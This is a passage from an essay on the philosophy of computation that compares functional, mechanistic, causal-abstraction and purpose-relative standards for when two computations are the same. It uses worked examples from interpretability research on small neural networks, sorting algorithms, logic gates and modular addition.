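Another criticism concerns how philosophers describe the supposed examples. They count hunger in humans and hunger in octopuses as one mental state because both lead to a search for food. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, point out that humans and octopuses look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. If we ignore these differences but treat every difference between the two brains as important, we describe hunger at a coarse grain and the brain at a fine one, and that mismatch alone could produce multiple realization. If we describe both at the same grain, kinds of hunger match kinds of brain activity, whether we use one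 broad kind of each or many narrow ones.

Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists themselves usually describe brains coarsely. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann published a study of the cortex based on 55 species of mammal, giving the same number to areas he judged to correspond across species. Researchers still use his map of 47 areas in the human brain. Much of what they know about human vision comes from experiments on monkeys. In brain imaging they average results from many people, and clear patterns remain, which would be surprising if each person's brain worked in its own way.

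This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that they rely on the wrong sort of trait. Monkeys and humans inherited corresponding brain areas from a common ancestor, so we would expect those areas to work alike. A proper test would look at traits that evolved separately, so the octopus is a better case, but a map of mammal brains doesn't cover it.

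Weiskopf's more basic point is that matching the grains doesn't guarantee a one-to-one match. "Lateral inhibition" is a coarse description of one function, and three mechanisms that perform it can be described coarsely too, as "a tangle of nerve fibres", "cells in layers" and "an integrated circuit". Weiskopf also defends mixing grains in some research. An investigator who knows what a brain region does, but not how, will sensibly list several detailed mechanisms that could do it and try to eliminate them one by one. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a description of hunger and a description of neurons to have the *same* grain, since we have no common unit for measuring grain.

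Aizawa and Gillett respond with evidence of variation within species. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles, and their arrangement by angle differs from one macaque to the next. Even in adult animals, a small percentage of the spines on which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over some months. Aizawa and Gillett take such findings to support multiple realization in humans, both between people and within one person. But they admit that neuroscientists cannot yet connect this variation to a particular psychological capacity, so it remains open whether the differences in tissue amount to different ways of seeing.

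The grain argument identifies a common mistake, but it does not refute multiple realization. The mistake is to describe a function coarsely and its realizers finely without a reason. For example, someone might claim that two activations in a network both stand for "a name" but are different realizers because their numbers differ in the third decimal place.

### Four conditions for multiple realization

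If some differences between realizers matter and others don't, we need a way to tell them apart. Polger and Shapiro propose one in the APA's *On Multiple Realization*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. On their account, things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind.
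2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second system to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The differences between As and Bs in the second system are distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind in the first.

Digital and analogue watches meet all four conditions. Both are watches, but a jeweller repairing them would treat them as different devices. They differ in the parts that keep time, and this difference goes beyond those found among analogue watches. An hourglass fails condition 1 because Polger and Shapiro consider it too unlike a watch. Two analogue watches fail if the only difference between them is a slightly longer minute hand.

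Sorting programs show how the conditions apply to computations. Insertion sort goes through a list one item at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. QuickSort picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and then does the same to each group.

The two programs meet condition 1 if we classify programs by their results, since both return the list in order. They meet condition 2 if we classify programs by their steps, as computer scientists do when they call these two different algorithms. They also meet condition 3, which requires that the difference lie in what gets the job done, because inserting and dividing are the steps that put the list in order. Two copies of QuickSort that display their results in different colours would fail condition 3.

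Condition 4 excludes differences that only make something a slightly different example of its kind. Shapiro's example is two mechanical watches, one fast and one slow, that differ only in the length of a spring. Two copies of QuickSort are like these watches if one can hold 1,000 items and the other 2,000. QuickSort and insertion sort differ enough to be a case of genuine multiple realization. If we stop insertion sort halfway, the first part of the list is in order and the rest is untouched. If we stop QuickSort halfway, the list is divided into blocks that are in the right order, though the items within a block may not be. On 1,000 items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons on average and QuickSort about 11,000.

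Sorting is also a good test of Kim's argument. Suppose we know only that a program sorts correctly, and we time it on lists of 1,000 items already in order. Insertion sort needs 999 comparisons, while a simple QuickSort that always picks the first item as its pivot needs 499,500. Anyone who used one program's timings to predict the other's would be badly wrong, even though both programs return the right list every time.

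Polger and Shapiro use their conditions to dismiss many of the standard examples of multiple realization. In one, researchers rewired the brains of ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The ferrets learned to see with it, though less well than other ferrets. According to Weiskopf, Polger denies that this gave the function a second realizer, because the rewired region came to behave just as normal visual cortex does, so the same mechanism was working in a new location. Similarly, finding that a different component of a neural network does a job on some inputs doesn't yet establish that the job is being done in a different way.

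Polger and Shapiro draw a modest conclusion. They expect some psychological kinds to turn out to be identical to neural kinds and others to be multiply realized, and they accept that there may already be good evidence for a few of the latter.

### Two IBM computers

Miłkowski, in *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, doubts that computers are a case of multiple realization, though they are supposed to be the clearest one because the same program can run on very different machines. His example is the IBM 709, which used vacuum tubes, and its successor, the 7090, which used transistors. The 7090 was half the size, consumed 70% less power and ran about six times as fast, but the two machines had the same logical design and ran the same programs.

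Miłkowski asks what the function of such a machine is, and finds five possible answers:

| What we count as the machine's function | Do both machines have it? |
|---|---|
| The abstract causal organization of its computation | Yes |
| The outputs it gives for each input | Yes |
| The series of simpler steps by which it reaches an output | Yes |
| Its connections to printers, card readers and other devices | Yes |
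| Its full physical operation, including speed and typical faults | No |

Under the last answer, the machines have different functions, so they cannot realize the same one. Under the other answers they share a function, but Miłkowski argues that their hardware, described just as coarsely, is also of the same type. The difference between tubes and transistors would then matter no more than the difference between a corkscrew with four threads and one with five. He does accept some cases as genuine multiple realization, such as a computer with an Intel processor running software that imitates a PowerPC, a processor of a different design.

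Miłkowski's verdict on the two IBMs is open to question. An engineer who had to repair them would classify tubes and transistors as different devices. They switch currents differently, and this switching carries out the computation. The two machines also break down in different ways. On this classification, they seem to meet all four of Polger and Shapiro's conditions. Miłkowski reaches the opposite result because he classifies the hardware by its architecture. The example therefore better supports another of his claims, that whether something is multiply realized depends on our theoretical interests.

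Miłkowski suggests that people who think of the mind as a computer should stop relying on multiple realizability and use a weaker idea, organizational invariance, which he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A property is organizationally invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Replacing tubes with transistors can preserve the pattern, and we don't have to decide whether tubes and transistors are different kinds. This is an improvement for anyone comparing two computations, although they must still choose how much detail to include in the pattern.

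### Where a mechanism ends

Neuroscientists often split a kind when they find two mechanisms behind it. In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. He could no longer form memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers now distinguish declarative memory from procedural memory partly for this reason. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, argues that the inference from two realizers to two kinds has limits. He compares the memory case with the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's argument that the self is an illusion, which he considers only superficially similar.

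Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, raises a deeper problem for the mechanistic view. He argues that convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism stops and another begins. For example, a waiter's corkscrew works only when braced against the rim of the bottle, but nothing about corkscrews determines whether the rim is part of the mechanism or part of its surroundings. The choice of grain raises the same difficulty.

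Craver's argument implies that appealing to mechanisms cannot by itself settle what the functional standard left open. But our choice of which differences count is not arbitrary once we know what we want to predict. We can ignore the difference between insertion sort and QuickSort if we care only whether a program will return the right list, but not if we need it to finish on time when the list is already in order.

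## The causal abstraction view: the same structure under intervention

A researcher can change one of a network's internal values and run the network to see the effect. The causal abstraction view uses experiments like this to define when two computations are the same. On this view, a system implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables and changing the corresponding parts of the system have matching effects. Two internal states count as the same if they correspond to the same value of the same variable, even if they differ in other ways.

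### From machine tables to causal models

This view comes partly from David Chalmers's 1996 reply to Putnam's argument that every physical system realizes every finite automaton. In a machine table, each state is an undivided unit, so we could match a rock to a turnstile by calling the rock's condition at noon "state 1" and its condition a minute later "state 2". Chalmers proposed a stricter kind of automaton, whose states are lists of components. A system that implements it must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, keep this idea and use the mathematics of causation to make it precise.

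The causal abstraction view builds on work in computer science. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined when two causal models with different amounts of detail are consistent. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern studied the case in which each variable in the simpler model stands for its own group of variables in the detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to quantities spread over many neurons.

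A causal model consists of variables, the possible values of each, and a mechanism for each, meaning a rule that computes its value from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard use an algorithm that compares two pairs of items and determines whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists give tasks like this to children and animals to test abstract thought. The algorithm has seven variables, each with the value 0 or 1:

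- A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are the items.
- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B₂ to 1, it stays at 1 whatever A₃ and A₄ are, so the answer depends only on the first pair.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a neural network, and a simpler model H, such as this algorithm. We need two translations between them. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Let L_i be the detailed model after intervention i, and let Run give the values that all the variables end up with. The pair of translations is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

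τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. The equation requires the two results to be the same. Some states of L may have no translation, but every state of H must be the translation of at least one state of L. The same goes for interventions.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable of H has its own group of variables in L, and the groups don't overlap. A separate map for each group converts its values into values of the high-level variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and merging values.

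Multiple realization becomes relevant when we merge values. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. If we merge crimson and scarlet into "red", we lose nothing that affects whether the bird pecks.

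### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that implements the pair-comparing algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. We will use only 0 and 1 as inputs. The first hidden layer computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
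- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum is the distance between the first two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Call it *a*, and let *b* = h₃ + h₄ = |x₃ − x₄|. The four neurons of the second hidden layer compute ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output neuron adds the first two of these numbers, which gives |*a* − *b*|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

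y = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

An output of zero means "the two pairs show the same relation".

| *a* | *b* | Total before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same relation: both pairs match |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | Different relations |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | Different relations |
| 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | Same relation: neither pair matches |

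The network is always right on these inputs, but so is any other method that solves the task. To find out whether it uses *this* algorithm, we propose a matching between the network's parts and the algorithm's variables. The inputs correspond to A₁ to A₄. The neurons h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise, and h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way. C is 1 if y is zero. We ignore the second hidden layer.

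In an interchange intervention, we intervene on one input, called the base, using a new value from another input, called the source.

1. Run the network on the base (0, 0, 1, 0). The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the output is 0.01, so the answer is "different relations".
2. Run it on the source (1, 0, 1, 1). The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output is again 0.01.
3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source. The layer is now (1, 0, 1, 0), so *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and the output is 0. The answer has changed to "same relation".
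4. Do the same to the algorithm. On the base, B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. On the source, B₁ = 0. If we set B₁ to 0 in the base run, B₁ and B₂ are equal, so C = 1, which also means "same relation".

The algorithm correctly predicted the effect. The network gave the answer "different relations" on both inputs, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 swaps of this kind for B₁, 256 for B₂, and 4,096 that replace both at once from two sources. We don't need to try them all. The first hidden layer affects the output only through *a* and *b*, and after any of these swaps each of them is still 0 or 1. The four rows of the table therefore cover every case, and the algorithm's prediction is right in all of them. (Other inputs can give *a* and *b* other values, so this argument does not cover them.)

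The network also contains a simple case of multiple realization. The neurons h₁ and h₂ have values (1, 0) when the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) when the inputs are 0 and 1. The next layer uses only the sum of h₁ and h₂, so replacing one pair of values with the other never changes the output. Both pairs realize the same value of B₁, "the first two items differ".

### Which interventions to allow

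The match would fail if we could set neurons to any values. Suppose we force h₁ and h₂ both to 1 while the second pair of inputs match. The two neurons are equal, so B₁ is 1 under our matching, and the algorithm predicts "same relation". But the network adds them to get *a* = 2, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different relations".

No input can produce this state, because h₁ and h₂ are never both above zero. It seems unreasonable to reject the algorithm because of a state that the network never enters on its own. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which requires a constructive abstraction to hold only for values that the detailed model produces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "input-restricted" for much the same idea. An input-restricted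 intervention can insert only values taken from a run on some input, though that run may already include other input-restricted interventions. Sutter and colleagues note that machine learning researchers typically use this notion.

The restriction limits the claim to a set of inputs. New inputs may produce internal values that earlier swaps did not test.

### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The small network has an IIA of 100% under the matching above. If we had matched B₁ to h₁ alone, only 176 of the 256 swaps for B₁ would give the predicted output, an IIA of about 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For example, with the base (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source (0, 1, 1, 1), the algorithm predicts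 that the answer will change to "same relation", but h₁ is 0 in both runs, so the swap does nothing.

The network's task accuracy is the same under either matching, so IIA measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. The two measures coincide only if the base and the source are always the same input, so that each swap replaces a value with itself.

IIA is an average over the bases and sources the researchers choose, so a score of 98% can mean that a few swaps of one particular sort always fail. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that uses the largest mismatch instead of the average. IIA also compares only final outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect score for all variables to mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. In an actual experiment, the score supports this only for the interventions the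 researchers sampled.

### Values spread over several neurons

In the hand-built network, two neurons encode only B₁. Training usually produces networks in which several neurons jointly encode a value, and each of them also helps encode other values.

A single number can hold two variables, such as its tens digit and its units digit. Starting from 47, we can set the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 2, in either order, and get 92. If we set the tens digit again, the new value replaces the earlier one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that operations with these two properties have the same structure as ordinary hard interventions. We can therefore treat part of an activation as a variable, as long as we can change it without disturbing the rest.

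A rotation is one way to find such parts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only if both inputs are true. Suppose we think H₁ stores the first input and H₂ the second. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's value of H₁ with the source's. If we are right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were true.

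| Run | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with H₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The swap of H₁ fails because H₂ also carries part of the first input's value, and the swap leaves H₂ unchanged. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate the activations back by 20°, the first coordinate is x₁ and the second is x₂. If we then swap the first coordinate, rotate the result forward again and let the run continue, the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Someone who tested only individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network does not store its inputs separately.

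Here we could work out the angle from the weights. For a layer with hundreds of neurons, Geiger, Wu and colleagues search for a suitable rotation automatically. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights.
2. Propose an algorithm. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many rotated coordinates each of the algorithm's variables gets.
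3. Assemble examples, each with a base, one or more sources, and the output that the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap.
4. Run the network on the base and the sources, and rotate the activations in the chosen layer. Copy each variable's coordinates from its source into the base, rotate back and finish the run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation slightly so that the two agree better. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
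6. Compute the IIA for the final rotation.

The search changes only the rotation, adjusting it by gradient descent, the same technique that trains networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this approach "what-then-where" because researchers first decide what algorithm to look for and then search for where the network carries it out.

The method doesn't have to use every coordinate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotated activation as one part for each variable plus a leftover part, which holds activity irrelevant to the behaviour. Two activations can differ by any amount in the leftover part and still carry the same values for the variables. Researchers using DAS originally had to choose how many coordinates to give each variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless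 DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on networks they had trained on the pair-comparing task, with random lists of numbers as the items. They tested three algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA they found in the first hidden layer, both with DAS and with a search that matched variables to groups of whole neurons.

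| What the algorithm computes before the final step | DAS | Search over whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair match, and whether the second pair match | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Only whether the first pair match | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Nothing; it only stores the first item | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The networks therefore seem to compute whether each pair matches, with each result spread across neurons. The scores for all three algorithms fell to around 0.5 in the third layer, perhaps because the networks had already combined the two results.

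The researchers computed these figures on the same examples they had used to find the rotation, so a flexible enough search could score well by luck. As a check, they ran DAS on untrained networks, which contain no solution to find. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were vastly larger than their input. A high IIA is therefore better evidence when the search was unlikely to succeed by luck.

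### No computation without abstraction

Rotations are one kind of translation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard define as any re-description of a system's variables from which we can recover the original values. Under their "No Computation without Abstraction" principle, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. We may first re-describe the system, but each variable of the algorithm must then correspond to its own part of the new description, and interventions on the two must have matching effects.

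The principle's name alludes to Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Some philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states represent something. The principle is compatible with this view because it states only a necessary condition for computation. The paper also connects abstraction with representation. On its account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. In the hand-built network, h₁ and h₂ meet all three conditions. They carry information about whether the first two items match, and the output depends on that information. After our swap they were wrong, since the base's first two items were equal but the neurons carried the value "differ".

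Whether the condition is also *sufficient* depends on which translations we allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the condition as an analysis of implementation, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They have good reason for caution. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task if there is no limit on the translation.

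### When two activations carry the same value

We can now say when two activations, produced by different inputs, do the same thing. Suppose that an algorithm gives one of its variables the same value on both inputs. The activations both carry that value if they meet two requirements:

- Replacing either with the other never changes the output, whatever base we use.
- Replacing either with an activation that carries a different value changes the output exactly when the algorithm predicts a change.

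The second requirement rules out parts of the network that affect nothing, which would pass the first. We could swap the activations of such a part without ever changing an output, but that would not show that they carry the same value. For example, the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium hardly affect the answer to the pencil question, so we would learn little about what they do from swaps on that text that leave the answer unchanged.

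We could use the same approach to test whether head 15.14 does the same job in both tasks. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for "the word to copy". If the head's output carries that variable, then inserting its output from the pencil text into the run on the ring text should raise the score of "blue" as the next word, even though "blue" makes no sense there. If the score doesn't rise, the head's outputs in the two tasks don't share a format that later parts of the model can use interchangeably, even if "copying" describes both.

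This criterion is a testable form of functionalism, since an interchange intervention tests both the causes and the effects of a state. The algorithm predicts which value the source input should cause the activation to carry, and what effect that value should have in the base run. Swaps also create combinations that no ordinary run contains. In our example, h₁ and h₂ carried the value "differ" while the first two inputs were equal. An experimenter can therefore test some cells of a machine table that ordinary inputs never reach, though a functionalist's claim about a role covers more cases than any experiment can.

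Causal abstraction also deals with Block and Fodor's objection that a difference as small as "damn" versus "darn" can leave two machine tables with no states in common. We can merge the two words into a single value, "mild swear word", and check whether the two systems match under intervention at that level. The algorithm at that level does not distinguish the two words, so the difference between them no longer makes all the other states differ.

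Someone still has to choose the algorithm, and this choice sets the level of detail at which computations are compared. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, a program that orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. They start with a causal model that includes every comparison and swap, and simplify it step by step until its variables hold only the items of the sorted list. At that last level, bubble sort is the same as insertion sort or QuickSort, though it differs from both at the level of individual comparisons. Someone who holds the mechanistic view can therefore use the same test as a functionalist, but with a more detailed algorithm.

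An experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows how much can depend on this choice. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". Using DAS, they found a part of the model's activations that seemed to carry the value "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100%. By this test, an activation for "taxi" and "car" should be interchangeable with one for "dog" and "mammal". But when they searched within that part, they found it consisted almost entirely of two smaller parts, one for each word. The two activations are therefore the same under an algorithm whose variable is entailment but different under one whose variables are the words, and the model matches the second algorithm almost as well, with an IIA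 of 97 to 98%.

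## The purpose-relative view: no single standard of sameness

The functional, mechanistic and causal abstraction views all require someone to choose how finely to describe a role, a mechanism or an algorithm. The purpose-relative view holds that this choice depends on what the comparison is for, such as predicting errors or estimating running time, and that without a purpose, the question of whether two computations are the same has no answer.

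### Euclid's algorithm, twice

Computer scientists have looked for a definition of "the same algorithm" that is looser than "the same program" but stricter than "the same outputs". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that the obvious kind of definition, an equivalence relation, cannot capture what people mean by the phrase. Such a relation would put every program in exactly one group and count each group as one algorithm.

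Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two numbers. In the usual version, we divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. For 30 and 12, the remainder is 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. In the version closer to what Euclid wrote, we keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. So 30 and 12 become 18 and 12, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6.

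Most mathematicians would call both the division version and the subtraction version the Euclidean algorithm. But for 1,001 and 7, the first needs one division and the second 142 subtractions, and a child who has not yet learned to divide can carry out only the second. Translating both versions into a very simple programming language doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm. If the language represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the two programs become identical. If it represents numbers in decimal and uses long division, they stay different.

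Another of their examples involves purpose more directly. Suppose program Q turns one text into a second, and program P turns the second into a third. We can run Q, store its whole output and then run P on it. Or we can start with P and rerun Q whenever P needs another character, storing almost nothing. The first method needs memory proportional to the length of the text, while the second takes time proportional to the square of that length. Someone programming a small device would call these different algorithms, but someone with plenty of memory and time could call the difference an implementation detail.

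Blass and colleagues also doubt that "the same algorithm" is an equivalence relation at all. If it were, then whenever A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A would be the same as C. Many versions of QuickSort stop dividing the list once the groups contain M items or fewer, and finish with insertion sort. Changing M from 10 to 11 hardly seems to produce a new algorithm. But on a list of 1,000 items, enough of these small changes lead from pure QuickSort (M = 1) to pure insertion sort (M = 1,000). This argument is weaker than the one from purpose, because it shows that "same algorithm" is vague in the way "bald" is, and we can still recognise clear cases of baldness. In the memory example nothing is vague, and people with different aims still disagree about what counts as the same.

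Others have kept looking for a fixed standard. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, groups programs that are "essentially" the same, but concedes that this is a subjective decision. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) compares records of the steps programs take, but someone must still decide whether a division is one step or many. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, replaces equivalence with a one-way relation. Any program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the division version, but the reverse is false, because a program can find remainders in other ways. This relation is precise and often all we need, since whatever is true of every program for the division version is also true of every program for the subtraction version.

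### Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

In his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn defended strong equivalence as the standard for psychology. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps, built from the same basic operations, so that their use of time and memory varies with the input in the same way.

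Psychologists can test for this pattern of resource use. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a few digits and then asked whether a further digit was among them. Each extra digit in the set added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. A program that looks digits up in a table in constant time would give the same answers but would not be strongly equivalent to a person. But a matching pattern is weaker evidence than a mismatch. James Townsend later showed that a process that compares all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same response times as one that checks them in turn.

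To count steps, we have to know which operations are basic. Pylyshyn thought the mind's "functional architecture" settles this. It consists of the operations the brain provides ready-made, much as a processor provides a computer's basic instructions. One sign of a basic operation is that it doesn't change with what the person believes or wants. If minds have such an architecture, there is a fact about whether a given mind divides in one step or by repeated subtraction.

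This answers Blass and colleagues where the architecture is known, but it is hard to apply to neural networks. A network's ready-made operations are additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, and at that level hardly any two networks go through the same steps. If we compare larger units instead, such as attention heads, we again have to decide which units to use. Strong equivalence also suits a particular purpose. Psychologists want to explain response times and errors as well as correct answers, so they need a standard that takes account of all three.

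### One gate, two functions

Even a fixed level of detail does not always settle what a system computes. For example, an electronic gate might have two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are at 5 volts.

| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 and 0 V as 0 | Reading 5 V as 0 and 0 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
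| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND under the first labelling and OR under the second. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. The two descriptions are equally detailed, and both correctly predict the effect of any change to the inputs, so we cannot use interventions to choose between them.

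Oron Shagrir concluded in 2001 that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Suppose a gate has one input for each of a car's two doors. Each input is at 5 volts when its door is shut, and the gate outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If the output is meant to show that both doors are shut, 5 volts means "yes" and the gate computes AND. If it is meant to warn that at least one door is open, 0 volts means "yes" and the gate computes OR.

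Joe Dewhurst argued in 2018 that we can identify a computation without mentioning representation. On his account, the gate's computation is the pattern in which it responds to voltages, and AND and OR are only interpretations of that pattern. This gives the gate a single computation, but critics object that it makes sameness too strict, because a gate that works at 3.3 volts would never compute the same thing as one that works at 5. On the purpose-relative view, both philosophers describe a useful standard. A mechanic replacing a broken gate needs one with the right voltages, while the driver only needs to know about the doors.

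### Two ways to add on a clock

Neural networks that do modular addition are a good test case. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition that wraps around at 59. Networks of almost the same design learned the task perfectly but seemed to use different procedures.

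Both procedures place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, and the network stores a number as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1).

The Clock procedure adds the angles, which it does by multiplying coordinates:

- cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 + 0.87 = 0.87
- sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0 + 0.50 = 0.50

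The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, which is the number 1.

The Pizza procedure instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers, (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15° from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add to 1 lie on a single line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore get the answer by finding the nearest line, without multiplying the two inputs together.

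In Pizza, the closer a midpoint is to the centre, the harder it is to tell which line it belongs to. Clock gives the correct answer the same score for every pair of inputs *a* and *b*, but Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))|, the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Sum | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
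| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so Pizza gives the same output for both sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks make up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

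Zhong and colleagues checked this by restricting two trained networks to some of their circles. With three circles, the supposed Clock network got every sum right, while the supposed Pizza network got 91.4% right. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both procedures as versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when we divide it by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when we divide it by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each circle narrows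 the answer to a rough group of candidates, and several circles together identify it. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search method, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer builds it with a linked list or a queue.

So the verdict on Clock and Pizza depends on the level at which we compare them:

| What we compare | Verdict |
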